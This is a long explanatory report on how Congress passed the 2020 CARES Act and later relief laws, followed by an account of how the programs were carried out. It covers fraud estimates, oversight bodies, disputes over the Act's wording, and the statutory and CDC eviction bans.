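The drafters saved time by changing the terms of old programs instead of designing new ones. On March 20 McConnell argued for sending money to small businesses through "existing channels," so that nobody would have to build a new bureaucracy or redesign complex programs from scratch.

The bill routed aid to small businesses through a program known as 7(a), in which the Small Business Administration, a federal agency, guarantees part of a bank's loan. The drafters raised the guarantee to 100 percent and made the loan forgivable if the owner spent it on payroll, rent and a few other fixed costs. Rubio said an owner would go to a bank, fill out simple forms and never deal with a government office. He worried that too few lenders would take part, so the bill also let the Treasury approve new ones.

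Unemployment insurance was harder. Each state runs its own system with its own formula, and many used decades-old computers. Schumer wanted to replace each worker's lost wages in full, which would have required a separate calculation for every claim. The negotiators chose a flat $600 a week because states could add the same amount to everyone's check. That amount was roughly the difference between the average wage and the average benefit. A worker in Tennessee who had been getting $326 a week would get more than $900. Many low-paid workers would receive more than they had earned in their jobs, an issue that nearly delayed the whole bill.

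The household payments copied the 2008 tax rebates, as Senator Chuck Grassley, the Finance Committee chairman, pointed out. Legally, each payment was an advance on a 2020 tax credit, so the Internal Revenue Service could use the incomes, addresses and bank details on old tax returns to decide who qualified and where to send the money.

In April the political scientist Sarah Binder said on a Brookings podcast that even the structure of the oversight rules came largely from the 2008 bank rescue, when Democrats had pushed back in the same way. Borrowing it probably saved days, since both parties had accepted it before. But relying on existing systems limited what Congress could do quickly, because aid could reach only the people and firms those systems could identify.

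### How the Senate avoided its own timetable

Because the relief package changed the tax code, it was subject to the constitutional rule that bills for raising revenue must start in the House, although the Senate may amend them. The House applies this rule to bills that cut taxes as well as those that raise them, and it sends back Senate bills that break it. GovInfo's *Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security Act* (2020) lists McConnell's own bill, S. 3548, as going to the Finance Committee on March 19, and the bill went no further.

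Senate leaders used H.R. 748 as a shell bill, meaning a bill already in progress whose text they could replace. The House had passed it 419–6 in July 2019 to repeal a tax on expensive employer health plans, but Congress repealed that tax through a different law in December, so the bill was no longer needed. It was already on the Senate's calendar, so it did not have to go through a committee. After the Senate replaced the text, the House only had to accept the amendment.

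The Senate still had to agree to take up H.R. 748. A majority can pass a bill, but senators can keep debating unless the chamber votes for cloture, which limits debate and normally needs 60 votes. The votes on March 22 and 23 were both on cloture for the motion to take up the bill, before debate on the bill itself could begin.

The threshold is three-fifths of all senators in office, so an absent senator has the same effect as a no vote. On Sunday five Republicans were absent, and McConnell told the Senate that at least five of its members were in quarantine. Even if all 48 Republicans present voted yes, he needed 12 Democrats to reach 60, and he got none. The vote was 47–47, with McConnell switching to no at the end because only a senator on the winning side can ask for another vote. On Monday he voted yes and the motion failed 49–46. Doug Jones of Alabama was the only Democrat to support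 it.

Before Monday's vote, Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, told McConnell he feared that after cloture the majority could pass whatever it liked with 51 votes. McConnell replied that the Senate would have up to 30 more hours to negotiate, and that Democrats could still block the bill at a second cloture vote. He was right about the procedure, but if Democrats had voted to go ahead, they would have found it harder to explain a refusal two days later, when the pressure to finish would have been greater. The failed votes put the bill about two days behind McConnell's timetable, and in that time Democrats won most of their remaining demands.

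By Wednesday the leaders had a deal but little time. McConnell had warned on Monday that a single objection could delay action until Friday or Saturday at the earliest. The table shows what the ordinary cloture route would have required if the leaders had started again on Wednesday. It assumes that the Senate met every day and opponents used all the time the rules gave them.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
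| Wednesday, March 25 | Senators file for cloture on taking up the bill |
| Friday, March 27 | The Senate votes for cloture, and up to 30 hours of debate follow |
| Saturday, March 28 | The Senate takes up the bill, and senators file for cloture on the new text and on the bill |
| Monday, March 30 | The Senate votes for cloture on the new text, and up to 30 more hours follow |
| Tuesday, March 31 | The Senate adopts the new text and votes for cloture on the bill, with up to 30 more hours to follow |
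| Wednesday, April 1 | The Senate passes the bill |

One senator could therefore have delayed the bill by a week, even if the other 99 supported it. Under a 2013 Senate rule, if both party leaders and seven more senators from each side sign the cloture motion, the vote on taking up a bill comes the next day, with no further debate. Using that rule would have moved passage up to about March 30, still five days later than the Senate wanted.

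The alternative was unanimous consent, which lets the Senate skip its usual steps if no senator present objects. Four Republicans, Ben Sasse, Lindsey Graham, Tim Scott and Rick Scott, objected that the $600 supplement would pay some people more than their jobs had. Bernie Sanders of Vermont threatened to hold up the bill if they did not back down. To get their consent, McConnell offered the Republicans a vote on an amendment, on terms that Good Authority says "all but guaranteed it would fail."

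Under the agreement, printed in full in the Congressional Record for March 25, the Senate would take up H.R. 748 immediately and consider only two amendments: McConnell's replacement text and Sasse's proposal to cap benefits at a worker's previous wage. Sasse's amendment and the final bill would each need 60 votes, so the minority kept the protection it would have had under cloture, without the waiting periods.

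The threshold mattered for Sasse's amendment, which tied 48–48. Manchin voted for it, while two Republicans, Collins and Cory Gardner, voted against. All four absent senators were Republicans, and Vice President Mike Pence could have broken a tie, so the amendment might well have passed under a simple majority. Democrats might then have abandoned the deal. After the amendment failed, the Senate passed the bill 96–0. Schumer said that senators had "packed weeks or perhaps months of legislative process into 5 days."

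### A vote without names in the House

In the House, the majority can set a short time limit for debate, so no single member can hold up a bill for a week. But most members were at home, some were ill, and the rules did not allow anyone to vote remotely. Pelosi wanted to pass the bill by unanimous consent, with almost nobody present, but Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, made clear he would object.

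Leaders then planned a voice vote, in which members call out yes or no and the presiding officer judges which side has won. Massie wanted a recorded vote, which shows how each member voted. Under the Constitution, one-fifth of the members present can demand one. Any member can also point out that the House lacks a quorum, the majority it needs to do business, which was then 216 members. If fewer than 216 had come, Massie could have stopped the vote.

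So members of both parties traveled back to Washington, some of them overnight, and sat spread out across the floor and the public galleries. After about three hours of debate on March 27, Massie asked for a recorded vote, but too few colleagues stood to support him. He then objected that there was no quorum. The presiding officer counted the members, found enough and declared the bill passed. Trump signed it that afternoon. Crowell & Moring's *Summary of COVID-19 (Coronavirus) Stimulus Legislation* (2020) confirms March 27 as the date of the House vote, though some accounts give March 26.

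Massie lost, but he had a point about accountability, since voters cannot look up how their representatives voted on the Act. His objection delayed the Act very little, but it showed how much the House depended on members being able to travel. In May the House let absent members vote through a colleague, but the Senate never adopted anything similar.

### One quick law in April, then eight months without a deal

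The small-business loans were so popular that the money ran out on April 16, less than two weeks after banks began taking applications. A week earlier, McConnell had asked the Senate for unanimous consent to add $250 billion. Democrats objected and proposed adding money for hospitals and state governments, and Republicans objected to that. Binder told Brookings that the obvious solution was to combine the two sides' priorities, as the CARES Act had done, and that McConnell was trying to make Democrats look like the ones blocking aid.

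Within two weeks the parties agreed to provide about $484 billion, most of it for small businesses, with $75 billion for hospitals and $25 billion for testing. The Senate again used an old House bill as a shell and passed the new text by voice vote on April 21. The House passed it 388–5 on April 23, and Trump signed it the next day. The Government Affairs Institute's *Lessons of Economic Recessions* put the total for the four relief laws at about $2.9 trillion. The April law had no new general aid for state governments, because Republicans would not agree to it and Democrats expected to get it in the next bill.

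That bill took 247 days. On May 15 the House passed the HEROES Act, a $3 trillion package with almost $1 trillion for state, local and tribal governments. The vote was 208–199, with one Republican in favor and 14 Democrats against. The Senate never voted on it. Senate Republicans released their own plan, the HEALS Act, on July 27. It would have cost about $1 trillion and initially cut the unemployment supplement to $200 a week. It also included McConnell's main demand, protection for businesses and schools against lawsuits over infections. It never came to a vote either, partly because Republicans disagreed among themselves. McConnell said that about 20 of his members thought Congress had already done enough.

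The $600 supplement expired at the end of July, and in August Trump used disaster funds to pay for a smaller one. In September 52 senators voted to take up a reduced Republican bill, eight short of the 60 it needed. The House passed a cheaper version of the HEROES Act on October 1, by 214–207. Five days later Trump told his negotiators to stop negotiating until after the election, then changed his mind and asked for a large package. Congress did pass narrow fixes in these months, such as giving small businesses more time to spend their loans, but it passed no general relief law.

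The deadlock ended in December, after a bipartisan group of senators proposed a $908 billion compromise. Curry and Lee describe the final deal as an "anti-logroll," because the parties reached it by dropping their most controversial demands. Democrats gave up general aid to state governments, and Republicans gave up protection from lawsuits. Congress attached the package, worth about $900 billion, to a bill that funded the whole government, and passed it on December 21. Trump complained that its $600 payments to households were too small, but he signed it on December 27.

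### Why the same Congress slowed down

McConnell, Schumer, Pelosi and Mnuchin led the talks throughout 2020, and the Senate kept its 60-vote rule, so neither the negotiators nor the rule can by itself explain why Congress acted so quickly in March and then stopped. The table shows some conditions that did change. The stock prices are for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and the unemployment rates are monthly figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

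| | Late March | Late April | August | Late December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock prices compared with February's peak | 34 percent lower at the bottom | 16 percent lower | New record | Above August's record |
| Unemployment rate | 4.4 percent | 14.8 percent | 8.4 percent | 6.7 percent |
| Time to or from the election | 7 months before | 6 months before | 3 months before | 8 weeks after |
| Relief law | $2.2 trillion | $484 billion | None | $900 billion |

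Market panic clearly affected the bargaining in March. After Sunday's failed vote, McConnell told senators that stock futures had dropped 5 percent, the point at which trading stops. On Tuesday, with a deal apparently close, stocks had one of their best days since the 1930s, though the Federal Reserve had announced huge new support for the markets the day before. But panic was not necessary for agreement. Congress passed another relief law in April, after the market had recovered about half its losses, and one more in December, when the market was near a record high.

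The official unemployment rate is a poor guide to job losses in March because the survey behind it was taken too early in the month. New claims for unemployment benefits are a better guide. On March 26 the government reported more than 3 million in a week, far above any earlier weekly total. The steep fall in unemployment after April made it easier for Republicans to argue that the country no longer needed trillions of dollars. Part of that fall was due to the CARES Act, so the law's success probably weakened the case for another one. Falling unemployment helps explain why Republicans wanted a smaller bill in July, but it is a weaker explanation for why Congress passed nothing. The parties reached a deal in December, when unemployment was even lower, although infections were by then at their highest level of the year.

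Binder puts more weight on blame. She argues that Congress acted in March less out of statesmanship than because neither party wanted voters to hold it responsible for blocking help. This fits the way McConnell handled Sasse's group, and it explains why he held two cloture votes he was likely to lose, since they let him accuse Democrats of obstruction. But the theory is hard to test, because fear of blame is easiest to see after Congress has acted. It also can't explain the summer unless something had weakened that fear. One possibility is that each party now had a bill to show voters and didn't have to compromise on a law. Democrats could point to the HEROES Act, which the House had passed, and Republicans could point to the bill that Democrats had blocked in September.

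A crisis does not guarantee that Congress will agree quickly. In March, just after the House passed Families First, Good Authority cited the long delay over Zika and predicted that a broader economic bill would be more difficult. Pelosi and Mnuchin had negotiated Families First in private and put it to a vote before critics could organize, but a slower negotiation would give both parties time to campaign against each other. The prediction was wrong about the CARES Act but right about negotiations for the rest of the year.

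Divided government lasted all year, so it cannot explain the change on its own, but it let each party block the other once they disagreed. The following year provides a rough test. Democrats won control of the Senate in January 2021 and used reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority there, to pass the $1.9 trillion American Rescue Plan without any Republican votes. President Joe Biden signed it on March 11, 50 days after taking office. It included $350 billion for state, local and tribal governments, the kind of aid that Republicans had refused for most of 2020.

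The election plausibly explains the worst of the delay, and Trump himself tied the talks to it in October. But the December deal had other causes. Government funding and two emergency unemployment programs were about to expire, and runoff elections in Georgia on January 5 would decide control of the Senate. Deadlines helped, but not always, since Congress had let the $600 supplement expire in July.

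The most convincing explanation is that the parties ran out of demands the other side could accept. In March each party had expensive priorities that the other could accept. Republicans did not object in principle to helping hospitals, and Democrats wanted to save small businesses, so the leaders could reach agreement by adding more spending. Binder calls this enlarging the pie. The April law used up most of the remaining easy trades and postponed the argument over state governments. By summer each party's main demands were unacceptable to the other, and a larger total could not resolve that. Curry and Lee's account of December supports this explanation, since the parties agreed quickly on the total and then got stuck on state aid and lawsuits until they dropped both. The explanation is incomplete, because they could have dropped both in July. The recovery and the election probably explain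 why neither party was willing to.

### Was it a good way to make a law?

Wallach (2021) gives the most thorough criticism, in a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank. He accepts that deals between leaders let Congress mobilize trillions of dollars very quickly. But he objects that Congress passed the March and April laws with little public debate about the hard choices of the pandemic, and never returned to them. It did not seriously look for compromises on lockdowns, testing or vaccine rules. It left these to agencies such as the CDC, which in his view clung to familiar routines. He thinks a more active Congress could have produced better policies and less bitter politics.

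Others objected to how few people took part. The Independent suggested that the process was perhaps the "least democratic, least inclusive" in American history and blamed social distancing for keeping ordinary members away. Senators voted on the 880-page final text within hours of its release.

Curry and Lee defend Congress, though on different grounds. They looked at 312 goals that majority parties announced between 1985 and 2024. Of the 152 that led to a law, majorities passed only 14 percent without significant support from the other party. They found that laws that leaders wrote outside the normal committee process were no more likely to pass on party lines than other laws. They also argue that laws with broad support last longer, because the next majority has less reason to repeal them.

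This is good evidence that Congress usually legislates by agreement, but weaker evidence about whether it acts when it needs to. More than half of the 312 goals did not become law. Logrolls like the CARES Act made up only 8 percent of the successes. In more than half of the successes, the majority began with a partisan proposal and gave up its most contentious parts. Curry and Lee acknowledge that broad agreement does not make a policy effective. They treat the December package as another example of problem-solving, which it is by their measure, but that measure does not account for the months that unemployed people spent waiting for it.

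Leaders' deals and ordinary legislating also overlapped in March. Working groups of senators who knew the programs wrote much of the Act, and the party leaders then settled what the groups could not. McConnell blamed this second stage, complaining that the groups had been reaching agreement until Pelosi and Schumer stepped in. But each group was responsible for only one part of the bill, so someone else had to make trades between parts, such as hospital money for looser conditions on corporate loans.

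Wallach's criticism is strongest for the period after April. In late March, a week of public hearings would have delayed aid by a week for millions of people who had just lost their jobs. By June, Congress had plenty of time but still held no serious debate about when schools should reopen or how regulators should approve tests. Leaders could settle disputes about money by adding more or splitting the difference, but there was no such easy compromise on schools and tests. Congress mostly left those decisions to governors and federal agencies.

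## From signature to payments: how the Act was carried out and what haste cost

Small businesses could apply for forgivable loans through the Paycheck Protection Program one week after Trump signed the CARES Act, but many unemployed workers waited a month or more for the benefits it promised. The table shows the implementation lag for four of the Act's largest programs. One of them, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, was a new benefit for self-employed and gig workers, whom ordinary unemployment insurance does not cover. The Paycheck Protection Program's opening date comes from Funder Intel, a small-business finance site. The unemployment figures are averages across states from a 2021 audit by the Labor Department's inspector general.

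| Program | How the money traveled | Start | Days after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paycheck Protection Program | Banks, with a federal guarantee | Applications opened April 3 | 7 |
| Household payments | Tax records and bank details already on file | First deposits April 11 | 15 |
| $600 weekly supplement | State unemployment systems | First payments about April 21 | 25 |
| Pandemic Unemployment Assistance | New program inside the same state systems | First payments about May 4 | 38 |

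The CARES Act became law 14 days after the declaration of a national emergency. Three of these four programs then took more than 14 days to pay anyone.

### Existing systems set the pace

Everyone who qualified for a household payment had the same right to it under the same clause, but some people waited months longer than others because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had less information about them. The IRS first paid people whose bank details appeared on a recent tax return, and tens of millions had their money by mid-April. Those without bank details on file had to wait for paper checks, which started going out later that month. People who earned too little to have to file a return often had to register on a website, and in September the IRS was still writing to about 9 million people who might have missed their payment.

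Practice probably also helped the IRS send payments quickly. After the 2008 rebate law, the first payments took 75 days, though partly because people were still filing the tax returns that the IRS needed. In 2020 the IRS reused its 2008 procedures, which did not check payments against death records. As a result, the government sent about 1.1 million payments, worth nearly $1.4 billion, to people who had died.

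Lending to small businesses was harder, because no federal program was large enough to distribute hundreds of billions of dollars to them. Autor, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program*, attribute the fast start to letting private banks issue the loans. Nearly 5,000 lenders approved about 1.6 million loans in 13 days, using up the first $349 billion by April 16. Over the life of the program, 94 percent of eligible small employers, weighted by their number of workers, took a loan.

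Banks could not keep up with demand in April and seem to have first served firms they already did business with, which tended to be larger. The rules also confused borrowers. The Small Business Administration (SBA) announced only after lending had begun that companies with publicly traded shares probably did not qualify. The Treasury warned that it would review every loan above $2 million and that some borrowers might face criminal charges. By July, nearly every firm that would borrow in 2020 had done so.

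State unemployment offices were the slowest. Their old computers already had trouble handling a record number of ordinary claims, and the offices took an average of 25 days to start paying even the flat $600 supplement. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance took almost two weeks longer, although the same offices ran it under the same law. The supplement was added to checks that states already sent, while the new program covered people for whom states had no wage records. These averages count only the first payment in each state, so they don't capture the delays for the many claimants who waited until summer.

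### What the money did

Almost every small business took a loan, which left economists with few similar firms without loans for comparison. Most firms with more than 500 employees could not borrow, so Autor and his co-authors compared firms with 401 to 500 workers to firms with 501 to 600. Their data came from ADP, a company that processes pay for more than 26 million Americans.

Employment in the two groups fell together until the loans began. About a month later, it had fallen by roughly 4 percent less at the smaller firms, but the gap had shrunk to under 2 percent by July and was gone by September. After adjusting for eligible firms that did not borrow, the researchers estimated that a loan raised employment by 4 to 10 percent in mid-May.

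Results for firms with 450 workers may not apply to restaurants with 12, which usually have smaller cash reserves. So the researchers also compared businesses with fewer than 50 employees that got loans early with similar ones that got them later. Five weeks after approval, employment at the early borrowers was about 12 percent higher. About two-thirds of that effect came from businesses that would otherwise have closed, at least temporarily.

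From these results, Autor and colleagues estimate that the 2020 loans saved between 2 million and 3 million job-years (a job-year is one job kept for one year). Each job-year cost $169,000 to $258,000, while the average worker in such a job earned about $58,000 in pay and benefits. Only 23 to 34 percent of the money therefore went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. The rest went to business owners, shareholders, landlords, lenders and suppliers. Nearly three-quarters of the benefit reached the richest fifth of households.

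That low share reflects poor targeting rather than theft. A firm that would have kept its staff anyway could take the money legally, and Congress wanted borrowers to be able to pay their rent. Congress later made the program more generous by loosening the conditions for forgiveness in June 2020 and then letting firms deduct expenses paid with forgiven loans. The tax change alone cost about $100 billion.

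Aid to households did more for people with low incomes. The Census Bureau's supplemental poverty rate, which accounts for taxes and most government aid, fell from 11.8 percent in 2019 to 9.1 percent in 2020, the lowest since the bureau began publishing it. The bureau calculated that household payments kept 11.7 million people above the supplemental poverty line and that unemployment benefits did the same for 5.5 million. The official poverty rate rose from 10.5 to 11.4 percent over the same period, but it is based only on cash income before taxes, which includes unemployment benefits but not tax credits such as the household payments.

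These numbers slightly overstate what the CARES Act achieved. They include the smaller payments that Congress approved in December 2020, and the bureau subtracted each benefit from people's incomes as if nobody without it would have found other work or help. But the gap between the two measures is too large for these problems to explain. Autor and his co-authors report that the Congressional Budget Office reached a similar ranking by another method. The office estimated that each dollar of enhanced unemployment benefits added 67 cents to national output, each dollar of household payments added 60 cents, and each dollar of business loans added 36 cents.

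### How much was stolen?

Estimates of pandemic fraud vary widely because they measure different things. An improper payment is any payment the government should not have made, or made in the wrong amount, including honest mistakes. Estimated fraud is a statistical projection from samples or warning signs. Proven fraud is what prosecutors have established in court, and it is far smaller than either.

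The main estimate for unemployment benefits comes from *Unemployment Insurance*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. In 2023, the Small Business Administration's inspector general published an estimate for small-business aid, which Fortune (2023) reported. Most of the remaining figures come from CBS News' *Small businesses got more than $200 billion in potentially fraudulent COVID loans*.

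| | Unemployment benefits | Small-business aid |
|---|---|---|
| Improper payments | $164 billion | Not comparable |
| Estimated fraud | $100 billion to $135 billion | More than $200 billion |
| Share of money paid out | 11 to 15 percent | At least 17 percent |
| Recovered by May 2023 | $1.2 billion of fraudulent payments | Nearly $30 billion seized or returned |
| Convictions by May 2023 | Not listed | 529 |

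Both agencies disputed the estimates. The Labor Department said GAO's model "likely overestimates the level of fraud," according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023), though it did not deny that fraud had been rampant early on. The SBA put likely fraud in its programs at $36 billion, less than a fifth of its inspector general's figure. The inspector general had counted loans with warning signs, such as several applications from one internet address, and the SBA argued that many of these would turn out to be legitimate. Both agencies had an interest in a low number, but the warning signs alone did not prove fraud.

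About two-thirds of the inspector general's total came from a different program, the COVID-19 Economic Injury Disaster Loans. The SBA made these loans directly, without banks to check borrowers. Around a third of that program's money looked suspicious, compared with about 8 percent of Paycheck Protection loans.

Among unemployment programs, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance had the worst record. The Labor Department eventually admitted that 36 percent of the program's payments were improper (Weidinger, 2026, *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud*). California officials traced 95 percent of their confirmed fraudulent payments to it, according to an American Enterprise Institute commentary. States could check an ordinary claim with the worker's former employer, but self-employed applicants had no employer to contact, and at first the program accepted applicants' own word about their work.

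Not all of this fraud involved CARES Act money, since the estimates run past 2020 and include funds from later relief laws. Shea (2023), in *COVID-19*, testified for GAO that most relief funds went to the intended recipients.

Prosecutors have dealt with only a small part of the suspected fraud. By December 2024 the Justice Department had charged more than 3,000 people and entities with pandemic fraud, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2025). The second Trump administration made such fraud a priority in 2026. In April SBA (2026) sent 562,000 suspected fraudulent loans, worth $22.2 billion, to the Treasury for collection and accused the Biden administration of "de facto amnesty" for the borrowers. By September SBA had suspended 870,000 borrowers over $39 billion in suspected fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eastern District of Texas joins DOJ Fraud Division, SBA, and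 SBA OIG* (2026). The criminal cases in that summer's campaign involved just over 160 defendants and about $245 million.

The SBA also referred more than $200 billion in suspected loan fraud to the IRS, according to the Moorefield Examiner's *SBA Referral Leads IRS to Investigate Tax Liabilities* (2026). That amount is similar to the disputed 2023 estimate, but the referral does not prove the estimate correct.

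Much of the unemployment fraud may never be prosecuted. In 2022 Congress gave prosecutors ten years to bring cases over the two loan programs, but it did not do the same for unemployment benefits. The Labor Department's Office of Inspector General warned in its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) that the deadline for bringing charges had begun to pass in many of its investigations. It had also found about $912 million in possibly fraudulent benefits linked to prepaid cards, most of it still on the cards.

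### Was speed the wrong choice?

Michael Horowitz, who led a committee of inspectors general overseeing the relief money, criticized the decision to put speed first. "It was a bad choice. It was the wrong choice," he told ABC News.

Autor and his co-authors reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the Paycheck Protection Program. They call it defensible to have given up targeting for speed, because the government had no system for identifying struggling small businesses, and building one would have delayed the loans substantially. Other studies they cite found that loans did more for employment when they arrived even a little earlier. In 2021 Congress limited second loans to firms that had lost revenue, and these better-targeted loans had no detectable effect on jobs. The researchers suspect they came too late, when the recovery was well under way. That is plausible, but evidence that late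 aid did little doesn't show that targeting was useless.

Canada's example shows that a government can deliver aid both quickly and selectively if it prepares. Canada limited wage subsidies to firms whose revenue had fallen by a set percentage, at first 30 percent. Autor and his co-authors argue that Canada and other rich countries could do this because they already had administrative systems for tracking hours and supplementing pay. The United States, they argue, lacked such systems and could only distribute aid broadly.

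Horowitz and the economists are partly talking about different failures. Using data the government already had to check whether applicants were real people would have been much quicker than working out how badly the pandemic had hurt each of several million firms, which would have taken months. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's *Fraud Prevention Alert* (2025) estimates that screening applicants by computer before payment could have stopped more than $79 billion in potentially fraudulent aid. Even if the true figure were half that, basic identity checks would probably have been worth a few days' wait for loans. The case for waiting is weaker for unemployed people who had already missed a paycheck, since being wrongly flagged could have left them with nothing for weeks.

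### Disputes over what the Act meant

Congress set aside $8 billion for tribal governments and told the Treasury to pay it within 30 days. The drafters borrowed their definition of a tribe from a 1975 statute. That definition mentions Alaska Native corporations, businesses that Congress created in the 1970s to hold land and money for Alaska Natives. But its final clause limits it to groups the government has "recognized" as eligible for certain Indian programs, and the government had never formally recognized the corporations as tribes.

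The Treasury decided that the corporations qualified, and several tribes sued. They argued that the last clause applied to everyone on the list and therefore excluded the corporations. The government replied that Congress was unlikely to have named the corporations only to exclude them all. A trial judge sided with the corporations, but an appeals court sided with the tribes. In *Yellen v. Confederated Tribes of the Chehalis Reservation*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the corporations on June 25, 2021. By then, roughly $500 million in emergency aid had gone unpaid for 455 days. A sentence in the Act saying whether the corporations counted would have prevented the case.

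The CARES Act gave the Pentagon $1 billion under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for expanding the supply of essential goods, to "prevent, prepare for, and respond to coronavirus." Many members of Congress understood this to mean masks and other medical supplies. Defense Department lawyers concluded that the money did not have to go to medical production, and within weeks the department had committed hundreds of millions of dollars to military suppliers, including makers of jet engine parts and dress uniforms. The department argued that the pandemic was hurting these firms too and that it had kept Congress informed. The House Appropriations Committee objected that the money was not meant for this, but nobody forced the department to pay it back. The drafters share the blame because the text was broad enough to support the Pentagon's reading.

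### The watchdogs

The special inspector general and the five-member Congressional Oversight Commission both watched the Treasury's lending fund. The Act also set up the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, made up of existing inspectors general, to follow relief money across the government, and it ordered GAO to monitor the spending.

Trump began to limit the new watchdogs on the day he signed the Act. In a written statement, he said he would not let the special inspector general tell Congress, without presidential supervision, that an agency had withheld information. On March 30 the inspectors general chose Glenn Fine, the acting inspector general at the Pentagon, to lead their committee. About a week later Trump replaced him in his Pentagon job, which made him ineligible to chair the committee, and Horowitz took over. For special inspector general, Trump picked Brian Miller, a White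 House lawyer, and the Senate confirmed him on June 2, more than two months after the Act became law. The commission started work in May with four members and no chair, because Pelosi and McConnell had to agree on one and never did.

Loose drafting also weakened oversight. In June 2020 the leaders of the accountability committee warned Congress that Treasury lawyers read the Act as exempting about $1 trillion, including the Paycheck Protection Program, from some of its reporting rules. The Act had two main divisions, with the oversight language in the second and most of the large programs in the first. In a similar dispute over Miller's powers, the Justice Department took a narrow view in 2021 of which programs he could investigate.

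Two of the three bodies no longer exist. Miller's office closed in March 2025, five years after the signing, and the commission's mandate ended that September. The accountability committee was due to end at the same time, but Congress extended it to 2034 in the Republican tax and spending law of July 2025. The committee's direct results look small next to the estimated losses. GAO reported that by 2024 its leads had supported over a hundred criminal charges and more than $16 million in recoveries. Its data systems may be worth more if agencies use them before paying out money.

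Ashworth (2025) reported that GAO completed its last required evaluation in 2025. Ordinary inspectors general still have most of the work but less money for it. The Department of Labor reported that its inspector general had spent all its special pandemic funding and had asked for $120 million for 2026, but the president requested only $91.4 million.

### Mistakes that more drafting time would have caught

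With a few more days, the drafters would probably have fixed the definition of a tribe, the limits on the Pentagon's money and the gap in the accountability committee's authority. A specialist checking the text could have spotted each problem, and each fix needed only a sentence or two. But some of the vagueness may have been convenient, because settling which Alaskan groups qualified would have forced senators to choose between constituencies in the middle of a larger negotiation.

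Extra time would not have modernized state computers or given the SBA data on which firms were losing money. That work takes years and has to start before the emergency. Congress has not made it a priority since. Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023) reports that Congress cut hundreds of millions of dollars in help for states in the 2023 deal to raise the federal debt ceiling, and that GAO said the cut would hurt efforts to prevent fraud.

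The weak fraud controls are harder to classify because some were deliberate. The Act barred the SBA from requiring tax returns for disaster loans and let applicants for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance certify their own eligibility. Lawmakers wanted to spare desperate people paperwork, but a week of questions from auditors might have persuaded them to require at least an identity check. Congress could also have corrected these rules once the first money was out, but it didn't tighten them until the relief law of December 2020, nine months after the CARES Act. The SBA estimates that 86 percent of the fraud in its loan programs took place in their first nine months.

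## One policy by two routes: the eviction ban as statute and as agency order

Congress banned many evictions in the CARES Act. Six weeks after that ban expired, the CDC imposed a wider one under a 1944 public health statute. Both bans protected tenants who had fallen behind on rent, so they allow an unusually direct comparison between a statute and an executive measure. The comparison is still rough because the bans covered different tenants at different stages of the pandemic.

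### The ban that Congress wrote

Section 4024 of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Temporary moratorium on eviction filings* (2023), covered a rental home only if the property took part in a federal housing program, such as rent vouchers, or had a federally backed mortgage. A mortgage counted as federally backed if a federal agency had made, insured or guaranteed it, or if it had been bought by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-chartered companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Estimates of the share of the country's rental homes that qualified range from 28 to 46 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CARES Act Eviction Notice Requirements* (2026). Few tenants know who owns their landlord's mortgage, so many could not easily tell whether the law protected them.

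For 120 days from March 27, 2020, landlords of these homes could not go to court to evict a tenant for unpaid rent and could not charge late fees. Tenants still owed the rent. Landlords could continue cases they had already filed and could still evict for other reasons, such as crime on the property. The section set no penalty for violations and assigned no agency to enforce it, so a tenant's main protection was to raise the law as a defense in court.

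A separate clause required landlords to give 30 days' notice before making a tenant leave and barred them from giving that notice until the 120 days were over. The clause had no expiry date, which caused a dispute that was still going on in 2026.

### How the CDC took over

The ban on filings expired on July 24, 2020, while the parties were deadlocked over the next relief bill. On August 8, Trump signed an executive order directing health officials to consider whether halting evictions was "reasonably necessary" to stop the virus from spreading between states. The CDC's own ban took effect on September 4, 42 days after the statutory one ended.

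The gap was probably shorter for tenants who had been covered by section 4024. The Congressional Research Service's *CARES Act Eviction Moratorium* pointed out in April 2020 that the law arguably kept landlords from removing these tenants before August 23, because landlords had to wait until late July to give notice. On that reading, these tenants were unprotected for about 12 days. Other tenants had never had federal protection, though some lived in states or cities with their own bans.

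The CDC's order applied to all kinds of rental housing, except in states whose own rules were at least as protective. But to claim the protection, tenants had to declare under penalty of perjury that they had lost income or faced very high medical bills, had tried to get government aid, would pay as much rent as they could, and had nowhere else to live. They also had to meet an income test, which anyone who had received a CARES Act household payment passed automatically.

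Unlike the statute, the order let landlords charge late fees, and the government's position was that they could also file eviction cases. But they could not have the tenant removed. A landlord who had a tenant removed anyway risked a fine of up to $250,000 and a year in jail.

The table shows each period when a federal ban was in force. The dates of the CDC's orders come from the Federal Circuit's *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024), a case about compensation for landlords.

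| Period | Legal basis | Days | Rental homes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 27 to July 24, 2020 | Section 4024 | 120 | Federally connected |
| September 4 to December 31, 2020 | CDC order | 119 | Nationwide |
| January 1 to 31, 2021 | CDC order, extended by Congress | 31 | Nationwide |
| February 1 to July 31, 2021 | Three CDC extensions | 181 | Nationwide |
| August 3 to 26, 2021 | New CDC order | 24 | Counties with substantial or high transmission |

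Congress extended the order once, for a month, in the December 2020 relief law. The same law provided $25 billion in rental aid, and the American Rescue Plan added $21.55 billion in March 2021. Democrats passed the second law through reconciliation, which is largely restricted to taxes and spending, so it was probably much easier to add rental aid than to extend the ban. The CDC, by then under Biden, kept renewing the order on its own.

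### What section 361(a) allows

The CDC relied on section 361(a) of the Public Health Service Act. Its first sentence authorizes regulations that in the agency's judgment "are necessary to prevent the introduction, transmission, or spread of communicable diseases" from abroad or between states. The second sentence lists ways to carry them out: inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals or objects. The list ends with "other measures, as in his judgment may be necessary." ("His" refers to the surgeon general, who originally held the power.)

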